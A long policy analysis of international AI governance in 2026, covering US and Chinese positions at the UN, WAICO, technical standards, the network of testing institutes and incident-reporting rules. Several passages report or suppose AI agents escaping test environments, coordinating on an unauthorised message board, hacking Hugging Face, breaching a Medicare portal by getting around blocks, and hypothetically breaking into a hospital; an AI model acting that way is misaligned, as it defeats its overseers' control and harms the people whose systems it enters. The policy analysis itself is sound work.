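Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set out the current American position at the Security Council on 23 September 2026. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). His main reasons were that the United States had already acted to keep frontier development safe, so new global structures to constrain it were unnecessary, and that lawmakers should answer to their own people. American representatives would regulate for Americans, and other countries should do the same for themselves. In February, Lovelace had also said that the United States would not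 cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

The appeal to elected lawmakers is a claim to input legitimacy. It is strong when a decision's effects stay in the United States, but fails when they reach people who do not elect the US Congress, such as Australians. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (de Mooij, 2026) notes that Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach on the day Kratsios spoke.

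The worry about authoritarian governments has some basis, since Russia wrote the November draft and its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. But even a majority of such governments in the General Assembly could not bind the United States, because the Assembly can only make recommendations and the United States can veto Security Council resolutions.

American officials seem concerned about where non-binding texts could lead. The United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but later voted against a similar one. Its delegation said the text could start down a path towards "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. International law does sometimes develop this way, so the concern is reasonable. It also means that weakening a UN proposal may not win American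 support.

### China's two answers

At the same Security Council meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their lead through monopoly. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and says every country should share in the technology.

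China has its own reasons to favour the UN, where it has a vote in the General Assembly and a veto in the Security Council. It has no seat in the G7 or the OECD. A UN norm in favour of sharing technology would also make American chip controls harder to defend. China's self-interest does not make the argument for the UN wrong, because a country can benefit from a fair arrangement. But it is much easier for China to support the UN in general terms than to let UN inspectors into a Chinese laboratory.

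China has also built an organization outside the UN. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered there. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). By November the agreement had 38 signatories, and Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) describes plans for members to exchange experience and technology, align national strategies and run joint research. The agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing.

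The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* lists Brazil, Russia, Indonesia and South Africa among WAICO's founders, but no major Western democracy. Judged by participation, WAICO, with 38 signatories, has a weaker claim to speak for the world than the UN, and it includes fewer countries than the G7's Friends Group. Some experts Tanner and colleagues consulted thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. It may still matter to governments that want training and cheap models soon, because the UN has little money to provide them.

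Countries can join without taking China's side. Indonesia also belongs to the Friends Group. Kazakhstan signed in Shanghai three weeks after joining Pax Silica, the American-led group on chips and rare earths. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports conversations with officials in Geneva who were wary of Chinese models and of swapping dependence on one superpower for dependence on another. Tanzania relies on a fibre network that Chinese firms built, but the head of its technology commission is developing a national AI model on which local startups can use either American or Chinese technology.

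### Developing countries and civil society

Developing countries make up most of the UN's membership, so they gain the most when each country has one vote. Cuba argued in November that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI and in setting the rules for it. The Russian draft appealed to that wish by calling for wider access to the technology and warning against letting a few companies and states monopolise it.

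Yet the draft received only 79 votes, so more than 50 of the bloc's 134 members did not vote for it. Some opponents had narrower objections than the United States. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its concerns were mainly procedural, and the EU complained that the text was an attempt to influence the 2027 review before governments had discussed it. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

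Civil society groups mostly want the UN to do more, and they want a share of control over it. Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for agreed "red lines", or uses of AI that everyone would treat as unacceptable. This comes closest to a hard limit, but the alliance defines the lines by harm to human rights, democracy and society and does not mention a model's capabilities. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) wanted governments to adopt the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. In climate law, this means all countries share a duty, but those that did more to cause the problem, or have more means to solve it, must do more. For frontier AI, most of the burden would fall on the United States and China, where a hard limit would have to apply first anyway.

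Komaitis argues that the UN consults such groups without sharing power with them. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU launched in July, partly supports this. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, but Stokel-Walker reports that none come from civil society or universities. Campaign groups have a legitimacy problem too, since nobody elected them. They have a good claim to be heard because they often notice harm before governments do, but a weaker claim to a vote.

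### Influence without rules

UN officials expect few binding rules. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible". The ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, thinks the same of binding frameworks on AI in the present climate. Officials have reason to promote their own organisations, so these admissions are more credible.

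A body that cannot make rules may still influence them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two UN agencies set up in 1988, has never had the power to regulate emissions. Its first report, in 1990, helped lead to the climate convention that governments signed two years later. In 2015 governments asked it to study what limiting global warming to 1.5°C would involve. Its scientists concluded in 2018 that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall to net zero by about 2050, and many governments then adopted that date as a target.

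Efforts to cut emissions have had much poorer results. The world now emits over 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels each year than it did in 1990. Governments also kept arguing after they approved the climate panel's summaries. In December 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN conference "welcome" the panel's report on 1.5°C of warming.

Governments do not approve the AI panel's text, so it can report every year, while the climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a full set of assessments. The AI panel can also publish short briefs. A September brief described how OpenAI agents had broken out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months is quick for an international body, but Oweke notes that the briefs get less scientific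 scrutiny than the yearly reports.

Access to evidence is a bigger difficulty. Climate scientists can measure the air without an oil company's permission, but much of the evidence about frontier models is held inside a few laboratories. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI depends on what those laboratories and the testing institutes choose to release. Its *Preliminary Report* warns of a related problem, that clear evidence may come too late for governments to use.

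Governments could make better use of the UN's scientific panel on AI by asking it conditional questions, as they asked the IPCC about 1.5°C of warming. They might ask which measurements would show that a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and how well existing tests capture that ability. The question would fit the panel's mandate because the panel could answer it without telling anyone what to do. Developing countries would have less reason to dismiss the answer as a rich countries' test than if it came from the G7. The United States might still dismiss it, since it voted against appointing the panel's members.

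## Technical standards and shared testing

If governments asked the UN panel how to measure whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, someone would still have to turn the answer into a test that laboratories in London and Nairobi could run the same way. Standards bodies develop such tests for many other products, and a network of government institutes has been trying to do so for AI since 2024.

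### From a principle to a certificate

People use "standard" loosely, so it helps to distinguish a principle, a technical standard, a test method and a certificate when discussing the rule on tests before release. The table gives an invented example of each for AI help with biological weapons.

| Type of text | Example | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Developers should assess severe risks before releasing a model | Almost everything, including which risks are severe |
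| Technical standard | The developer must measure how far the model raises a novice's chance of success, and the rise must not exceed 10 percentage points | How to measure the rise |
| Test method | Recruit 200 novices, give half of them the model and the internet and the other half only the internet, set them a harmless task that needs the same skills, and compare success rates | Whether the laboratory followed the instructions |
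| Certificate | A signed statement that a named version of the model met the standard on a given date | Whether the certifier was competent, and whether the model has changed since |

Suppose 10 of the 100 novices with only the internet succeed, and 25 of the 100 with the model. The measured rise is 15 points, but the usual margin of error for groups of this size is about 10 points either way. The true rise could plausibly be from 5 to 25 points, so the test does not show whether the model is over the limit. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the range narrows to 12 to 18 points, and the model fails. A useful standard would have to specify how many people to test and what happens when the result is unclear.

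### How ISO, IEC and the ITU write standards

ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint subcommittee they set up in 2017. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat. By August 2024 the subcommittee had published 31 standards and was working on 36 more, according to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024).

ISO describes six stages:

1. National standards bodies on the committee vote for three months on whether to start the project. A simple majority must agree, and at least five must nominate experts.
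2. A working group of experts writes a draft. The experts act as individuals and do not represent their countries.
3. The national bodies on the committee comment, and the experts revise the draft until the committee reaches consensus.
4. All full ISO members may comment and vote on the revised draft over three months.
5. Members vote yes or no on the final text over two months.
6. The secretariat in Geneva publishes the standard.

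In each of the last two votes on an ISO standard, a draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose a committee has 30 participating national bodies, and 21 vote for a draft and nine against. The draft has its two-thirds, but more than a quarter of the votes are against, so it goes back for revision. If six other ISO members also vote yes, the nine opponents are exactly a quarter of the 36 votes and the draft passes. Neither the United States nor China could block a draft alone, as the United States can in the G7, but either could with enough allies.

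An older planning sheet from ISO allows three years for a standard by default and two on an accelerated track.

Companies take part in the ITU alongside member governments, and most of its standards go through a fast-track procedure, which ITU's *Standards approval* describes. Once a group of experts considers a draft mature, all members have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises a point of substance, the ITU treats the standard as approved. Otherwise the experts revise it and members usually get three more weeks. Approval takes two months on average, compared with about four years for approval and publication in the mid-1990s. The two months exclude the time experts spend writing the draft.

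The fast track is only for texts without policy or regulatory implications, which ITU (2024) says do not require formal consultation of member states. Texts with such implications follow a slower procedure.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Parliaments can give legal effect to a standard without making it compulsory. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a European "harmonised" standard gets a "presumption of conformity": regulators assume the company has met the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may use another method, but then it has to persuade the regulator that the method meets those requirements.

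Buyers can require a certificate, just as a ministry could require an audited report to the OECD. Insurers also have an interest in standards. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed a laboratory that tested electrical equipment, which became Underwriters Laboratories. AI insurers could charge less to cover models that pass agreed tests. Lower premiums could encourage developers to prevent ordinary losses, such as a leak of customer data, but no insurer could cover the losses from a pandemic, so premiums would give developers little reason to prevent one.

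Trade law gives international standards influence over countries that had no part in writing them. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, governments that regulate products must use relevant international standards as a basis, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose. If Japan required biological tests for AI products and based them on an ISO standard, a country that objected would have to show that the tests were an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If Japan wrote its own tests instead, it would have to justify them when another member asked. Governments must also accept foreign test results whenever possible, provided they find the foreign procedures equivalent to their own. This requirement would give mutual recognition of AI tests some legal support.

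The WTO rule has three limits. First, it applies when a government chooses to regulate, so it would not make the United States or China require any tests. Second, governments may depart from international standards for reasons of national security, which many governments would cite for frontier AI. Third, da Fonseca Azevedo lists whether the agreement covers AI as an unsettled question. The agreement covers goods, such as a robot, but a model that runs on a remote server looks more like a service. Locks (2023), in slides on trade law and digital products, connects AI with eight trade agreements and negotiations, including the WTO's separate agreement on services.

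### What exists for frontier models

There are many AI standards, but the best-known ones cover how companies manage AI or how well a product works. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a company's policies, risk assessments, division of responsibilities and internal audits. Outside auditors can certify companies against it, and Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. An auditor can check that a developer assessed a model's biological risks and that the right manager approved the release. But the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a certified company could release a dangerous model.

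The ITU has a standard, recommendation F.748.44, for testing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products are built. According to ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), the recommendation received final approval on 16 March 2025, 51 days after the ITU's experts consented to it. Its backers call it the world's first international standard for benchmarking such models. Its table of contents has headings for understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, but none for dangerous capabilities.

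Similar ITU standards are meant to help industry test and select models, according to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*. One adds security and ease of interaction to the qualities to assess, and another measures how quickly a model starts to answer. These measures are useful to a company choosing a supplier, but a model could score very well on all of them and still explain how to make a weapon.

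An international initiative began work on a testing system for foundation models in July 2026, at the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva. Stokel-Walker reports that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the effort, which builds on F.748.44, and that supporters present the system as global public infrastructure. The agenda for a workshop at the summit, published in Future Ethics' *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026), included shared benchmarks and "responsible AI development", but the organisers called the workshop an open, exploratory discussion. It is too early to tell whether the initiative will test for severe risks.

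The summit also launched a group on verifying the identity of AI agents, with support from Huawei, the French company Thales and the French and South Korean governments. The group's work could help with incident notification. If the agent that entered the Medicare portal had carried a reliable identifier, Australian officials might have been able to trace it to OpenAI without waiting for an email. But an agent that gets around blocks might also get around a requirement to identify itself.

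ETSI, a European body that began with telecommunications standards, has worked mainly on security. Its 2025 specification on securing AI contains 13 principles for protecting models and systems from attacks such as tampering with training data. Following these principles would make a dangerous model harder to steal, but would not show whether a model is dangerous.

At the European Commission's request, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards meant to support the EU AI Act. The standards were due in August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported that April that they would not be ready until 2026. In October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed to have a small group finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available in the last quarter of 2026. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the shortcuts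 could undermine consensus. Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, describes heated debates among hundreds of experts about working methods and participation rules.

After a standard is published, the European Commission must still check it against the law before companies can rely on the presumption of conformity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies have used the delay to argue for postponing the law itself. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* quotes the industry group Chamber of Progress asking for "the same breathing room" that policymakers had given themselves.

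Even when complete, these standards will do little for frontier safety. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) links them to the requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants. For general-purpose models, the EU relies for now on a code of practice.

### The network of testing institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to shared work on frontier tests. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

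The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a British government release, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. American politics may also have played a part, since a name about measurement could have made it easier for the United States to stay. Washington had already removed "Safety" from its own institute's name, and in 2026 the US standards agency NIST did the same with a consortium of companies and researchers.

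The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint testing exercises. In the pilot, in November 2024, the network tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and compared how differences in method affected the results. In February 2025, members examined how well models followed safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry.

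The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third and largest such exercise, which tested AI agents. Institutes from eight countries and the European Commission took part. The United States is not listed as a participant.

Half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models were given about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, with about 1,200 software tools to use. The safer model behaved acceptably in at most 57% of cases in any language, and the other in at most 35%. In an earlier exercise on conversation, the best rates were about 99%. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different, but it suggests that a model safe in conversation may be much less safe when it can act.

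Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people checked the judgements. The judges disagreed with the people 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. Suppose a standard required safe behaviour in 60% of cases, and people found that a model behaved safely in 50%. A judge that disagreed with them in 23% of cases, always on the lenient side, would rate the model safe in 73% and pass it.

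The other half of the exercise measured hacking ability. Institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two models ten attempts at each task and then varied the settings. They found faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed. The models could have solved those tasks in other ways, but such faults can make a model look less capable than it is, which is more dangerous in a safety test than making it look more capable.

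The testing was meant to improve the methods. Because UK AISI did not name the models, regulators learned how to run a better test but could not tell which products to worry about.

In July 2026, 20 months after it began, the network completed its first guidance on best practice. The guidance is for independent evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, getting a model to show its full ability, keeping logs and making results comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It builds on a document from the US agency NIST.

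The network cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release, and its guidance does not oblige members to accept each other's test results. Its institutes depend on national law or the goodwill of developers. The British institute, for example, did not get Mythos 5.1.

### Are standards the most practical place to cooperate?

At the Geneva summit, Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardisation bureau, argued that international standards are the most practical entry point for cooperation on AI. Jamoussi has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument has some merit. The United States rejects global governance of AI at the UN, yet NIST is preparing "zero drafts" of testing standards to submit to standards bodies led by the private sector. China takes part in the same organisations. Few other forums have both countries working on technical texts, and the work there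 doesn't require a president's signature.

That makes it practical to agree on a text, but agreement doesn't necessarily change what developers do. The ITU could approve F.748.44 in 51 days partly because it contains no difficult requirements. Agreement may also be getting harder. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, told Stokel-Walker that consensus has become much more difficult to reach in a fragmented world.

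A more serious problem is that nobody yet knows how to test frontier models well. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) reports that officials in Geneva repeatedly complained that they had no dependable way to evaluate AI systems. The UN panel found no solid framework for testing several agents together. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that network members agree that evaluators should set clear objectives and report their uncertainty, but leave open how to test a whole system rather than just the model inside it. If a standard fixed today's tests for five years, dangerous models could pass them and be certified.

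Standards bodies can avoid some of this by starting with the parts that change slowly. They could specify what a laboratory must record, how it should calculate its margin of error and what training its staff need, and leave the test tasks to government institutes that can replace them every few months. ISO/IEC 17025 already sets general competence requirements for testing laboratories. The tasks should probably stay out of a published standard anyway, because developers could train their models to pass a test they had read, and detailed questions about pathogens might help an attacker. Canada's institute, in a paper for the network, favours as much openness as possible but would withhold such material.

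Critics also worry about who writes the standards. Companies can pay engineers to spend years on a committee, but few charities or small countries can. A complaint to the European Ombudsman questioned the mix of experts on the European AI committee and the transparency of its rules. At the ITU, critics more often worry about China. Capelouto reports that Chinese firms helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance that many developing countries adopted. A huge Chinese delegation attended the 2026 summit, while senior Trump administration officials and the heads of the leading American laboratories were absent. Chinese organisations also lead a new ITU group on "embodied" AI, such as robots.

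This is good evidence that China takes the ITU seriously, but attendance at a summit does not show who wins arguments in a drafting committee. Microsoft, Google and Meta also had a strong presence in Geneva. A text is not necessarily bad because China led the drafting. China led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving, and all the major car-making powers supported them. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's group on cybersecurity standards, blamed Western neglect and said Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. If he is right, Western governments could do a good deal about it by paying for their experts' time, though poorer countries would need outside funding to do the same.

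The objection that technical committees end up making political choices is harder to answer. Setting the limit of 10 percentage points in the invented standard means deciding how much extra risk the public should bear, and an engineer is no better placed to decide that than anyone else. Leaving a language out of a test is also a choice about whose safety counts. Future Ethics notes that the UN panel's report gives the example of AI translating "smallpox" as "syphilis" in Tigrinya, which several million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Yet the ITU handled F.748.44 under its procedure for texts with no policy implications.

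Governments are often advised to set the acceptable level of risk and leave the measurement to engineers. This is a sensible division, but the choice of test method can still determine whether a model is allowed. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. If the test allows one attempt, the model has a 5% chance of success. If it allows ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A government that set the limit at 20% would allow the model under the first test and ban it under the second. Officials would need to understand the technical annex well enough to notice how many attempts it specifies, and to send it back if that number did not reflect how a determined attacker would behave.

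## Conflicting national rules and overlapping forums

"Fragmentation" can mean differences between national laws or many international forums working on the same subject. Laws can differ even when two governments read the same technical annex, because each may choose different limits, and a developer that sells in both countries must satisfy both. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), the UN panel found that more than 40 AI governance frameworks and guidelines already exist, and that they are inconsistent and rarely tested.

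Conflicting national rules and overlapping forums have different remedies. A country can align its law with a neighbour's without any new forum, and merging two forums does not change any country's law.

### When differences between laws do harm

National rules conflict only when obeying one means breaking another. If one country requires a report within three days and another within 15, a company can obey both by reporting within three. In June 2026, the American access order barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to demand access to models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The American order had ended by then, but a similar one now could leave a developer unable to obey both the order and the Commission.

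Duplication is a more common problem. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among officials and experts. Some argued that organisations spend effort reconciling overlapping duties instead of improving their practices, and they thought small organisations and public bodies suffered most. This is a good reason to align rules for ordinary AI products, but a weaker one for frontier models, because their developers can afford lawyers to reconcile the duties.

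Some variety in national rules is useful because governments can compare the results of different approaches, and because a single worldwide rule may be only as strict as the most reluctant government will accept. Participants in the same discussion wanted countries to remain free to set higher standards. One suggested that laws need only be compatible, meaning they can coexist despite their differences, whereas technical systems must be able to exchange information.

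### The rules in force in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Main rule for frontier models | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models and report serious incidents | Binding since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| US, federal | An executive order of June 2026 asks developers for up to 30 days' access before release | Voluntary |
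| California | SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to report critical incidents | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York | The RAISE Act imposes similar duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China | Several regulations cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services for the public | Binding |
| South Korea | The AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents | Binding since January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines |
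| Japan | The AI Promotion Act asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate and give advice | In force since 2025, without fines |

The laws set different thresholds for training compute. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, while California, New York and South Korea use 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the frontier rules only in the EU. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to between five and 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU threshold within a few years.

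China's rules focus mainly on the output of AI services offered to the public. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes duties to label AI-generated content, respect intellectual property in training data and keep output consistent with Communist Party doctrine. The 2023 regulation on generative AI does not cover research that a company has not offered to the public in China.

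None of these laws sets a common hard limit or prescribes a common test. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 only requires developers to explain whether and how they handle catastrophic risks. The EU code goes further, because a company that signs it must write its own criteria in advance for which risks are acceptable and add safeguards if a model fails to meet them.

The American federal order is the hardest to compare with the others. Tanner and colleagues report that officials use a classified process to designate the models it covers, and that the order rules out compulsory licensing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge but does not specify what they should test for during the 30 days.

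### One incident under three sets of rules

Suppose a Californian company has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, sells it in Europe and operates it in New York. In early 2027, with New York's law in force, the company's agent escapes from an internal test and breaks into a Belgian hospital's computers. The hospital permanently loses some of its records, and a patient dies because treatment is delayed. The company has already stopped the agent when it learns, at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, that its model was responsible.

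The EU deadlines below come from the code of practice, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the AI Act. The New York deadlines come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the California deadlines come from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*.

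| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the incident counts | Infrastructure disruption, a serious cybersecurity breach and a death | Loss of control that caused a death | Loss of control that caused a death |
| Time allowed | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for the breach, 10 for the death | 15 days | 72 hours |
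| Deadline | Wednesday 3 March, or Saturday 6 March if the disruption does not count as irreversible | Tuesday 16 March | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| Recipient | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

If the agent were still endangering patients, both states would also require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

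After its initial report to the EU's AI Office, the company would have to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If it resolved the incident on 1 May, it would owe updates by 31 March and 28 April and a final report by 30 June. Including the two state reports, it would file six documents in about four months.

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the deadlines. If the hospital had recovered its records and nobody had been hurt, the EU code would still require the company to report a serious breach within five days. The two states count a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They also count harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, they would require a report only if the model had deceived the company to get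 around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Medicare breach was therefore probably not reportable in California, although SB 53 was in force when it happened. Even if it had been reported there, Australia might not have received the report. The statute, as quoted by Counsel Stack, lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which could be read to include foreign ones.

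### What a common form would save

New York and California each ask for four things in an incident report: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The EU code calls for seven in the first report, including the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. A company reporting the same incident under all three would give 15 answers on separate forms, or about nine on a combined form.

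The combined form would save a frontier developer only six answers, which hardly matters, but California would receive it 13 days sooner if the developer sent it everywhere by the earliest deadline. A common reference number would also stop people counting the same incident twice, an easy mistake when adding up the totals in California's and New York's yearly incident reports. California's first report is due in January 2027 and New York's a year later.

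Mutual recognition would go further, because one filing would satisfy several laws. New York already has a version of this. Its office may accept a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, if the company sends New York a copy at the same time. The June order created no such federal rule, and New York's law does not let the office accept European rules.

The EU code would not qualify under New York's rules, because it allows ten days to report a death and New York allows three. New York's rules, in turn, would not meet the EU's requirements, because they leave out most incidents in which nobody is hurt. The two sides would have to combine the EU's wider definition of an incident with the shorter deadline for each kind.

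The OECD is well placed to produce the form, since it already has a definition and a reporting format for AI incidents. The US government could block a formal OECD Recommendation, but California and New York could still adopt the form. Tanner and colleagues report that the two states have already coordinated on defining AI incidents. For China to use the form, ISO or the ITU would probably have to publish it as well. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York would still have to decide whether to recognize the form legally.

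Differences between California's and New York's rules can also be useful. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that both states require identical safety frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), made before New York finalised its law, noted that only California protected whistleblowers and only New York made developers register. In a few years, officials could see which measure had revealed more problems.

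The US federal government is instead trying to curb state AI laws. The order Donald Trump signed in December 2025 relies on lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. If the order succeeds, developers will have less paperwork, but American law may not require them to report incidents at all unless Congress acts.

### Several forums and nobody in charge

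International forums overlap even more than laws do. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Kal Raustiala and David Victor used the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same subject, with none in charge of the others.

Seeds and other plant material are one example of a subject governed by overlapping international rules. In 1983, an agreement at the UN's food agency treated plant varieties as a common heritage, open to everyone. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each state's rights over genetic resources on its own territory. WTO rules then required members to protect new plant varieties as intellectual property. Governments had to work out how to honour all three, often only when they wrote their own laws.

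Raustiala and Victor concluded that existing agreements usually limit what negotiators can write. They also concluded that governments take an issue to whichever body is most likely to give them the result they want, a practice known as forum shopping.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier inventory of more than 100 AI governance institutions, which found no hierarchy and little division of labour among them. For example, incident sharing is on the agenda of the G7, the OECD, the Paris Call signatories and the channel between Washington and Beijing. If they define an incident differently, no one has the authority to choose between the definitions.

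Forum shopping can save a proposal that has stalled in one forum. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States rejected it in the G7 the following year, so its supporters continued at the OECD. The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 with 15 members. Campaigners against landmines had used the same tactic in the 1990s, when they left a slow UN forum and obtained a ban through a separate treaty.

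Moving talks to another forum can also help a government avoid an unwelcome rule. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, describe how rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind. France's switch from the G7 to the Paris Call shows the limits of this tactic for other countries, because the United States did not sign the resulting text.

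### The case for and against one central body

A single organisation could reduce this overlap. Cihon and colleagues weighed six considerations and found that two favoured centralisation, two counted against it and two depended on how the organisation was designed. Later events have strengthened some of their points and weakened others.

A central body would have more political power than several separate ones. WTO rules carry such weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching them. Separate bodies can also undermine each other's goals. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and its parties did not agree to phase those down until 2016. However, a single powerful member can block a central body. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to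 hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, and a central AI body would be just as exposed to an American refusal to cooperate.

Efficiency and participation also favour centralisation, because attending many meetings is expensive. In the summer of 2026, a government that wanted to follow AI diplomacy needed people in Évian, Washington, Geneva and Shanghai within about six weeks. The UN reduced this burden without merging any forums by holding its Dialogue and two other meetings in Geneva in the same week, and other organisers could do the same.

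A central body has two disadvantages, slowness and brittleness. In the 1947 trade talks, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts averaging 26%. The round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree on 38%. A central body may also come under companies' influence or fail to adapt, with nothing to replace it. Cihon and colleagues noted that a scattered system collapses only if all its parts fail at once.

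That last point is weaker than it looks, because the parts can fail for the same reason. In autumn 2026, the United States turned down supporters of international rules at the Security Council, the G7 and the Paris Call.

Agreements with more members tend to have weaker obligations, which is another argument against centralisation. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept legal duties light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but it later left. The New Delhi AI declaration is similarly broad but undemanding. Separate agreements would let a major power accept incident notification while refusing a hard limit.

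Forum shopping could help or hinder reform. A strong central body would make it harder to move an issue to a forum unlikely to act on it, but if that body were deadlocked, reformers would have no other forum to turn to.

Policy coordination also depends on institutional design. Scattered trade agreements took decades to come together in the WTO, but AI bodies have moved faster in a few cases. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI combined their work on AI within four years of the partnership's launch, and the EU and the Council of Europe both used the OECD's definition of AI.

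Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommended watching whether existing forums contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps. By late 2026 the forums' texts seldom openly contradicted one another, and the forums cooperated a fair amount, but they had done badly at filling gaps. No forum had agreed a hard limit, and governments had no general duty to warn each other of incidents.

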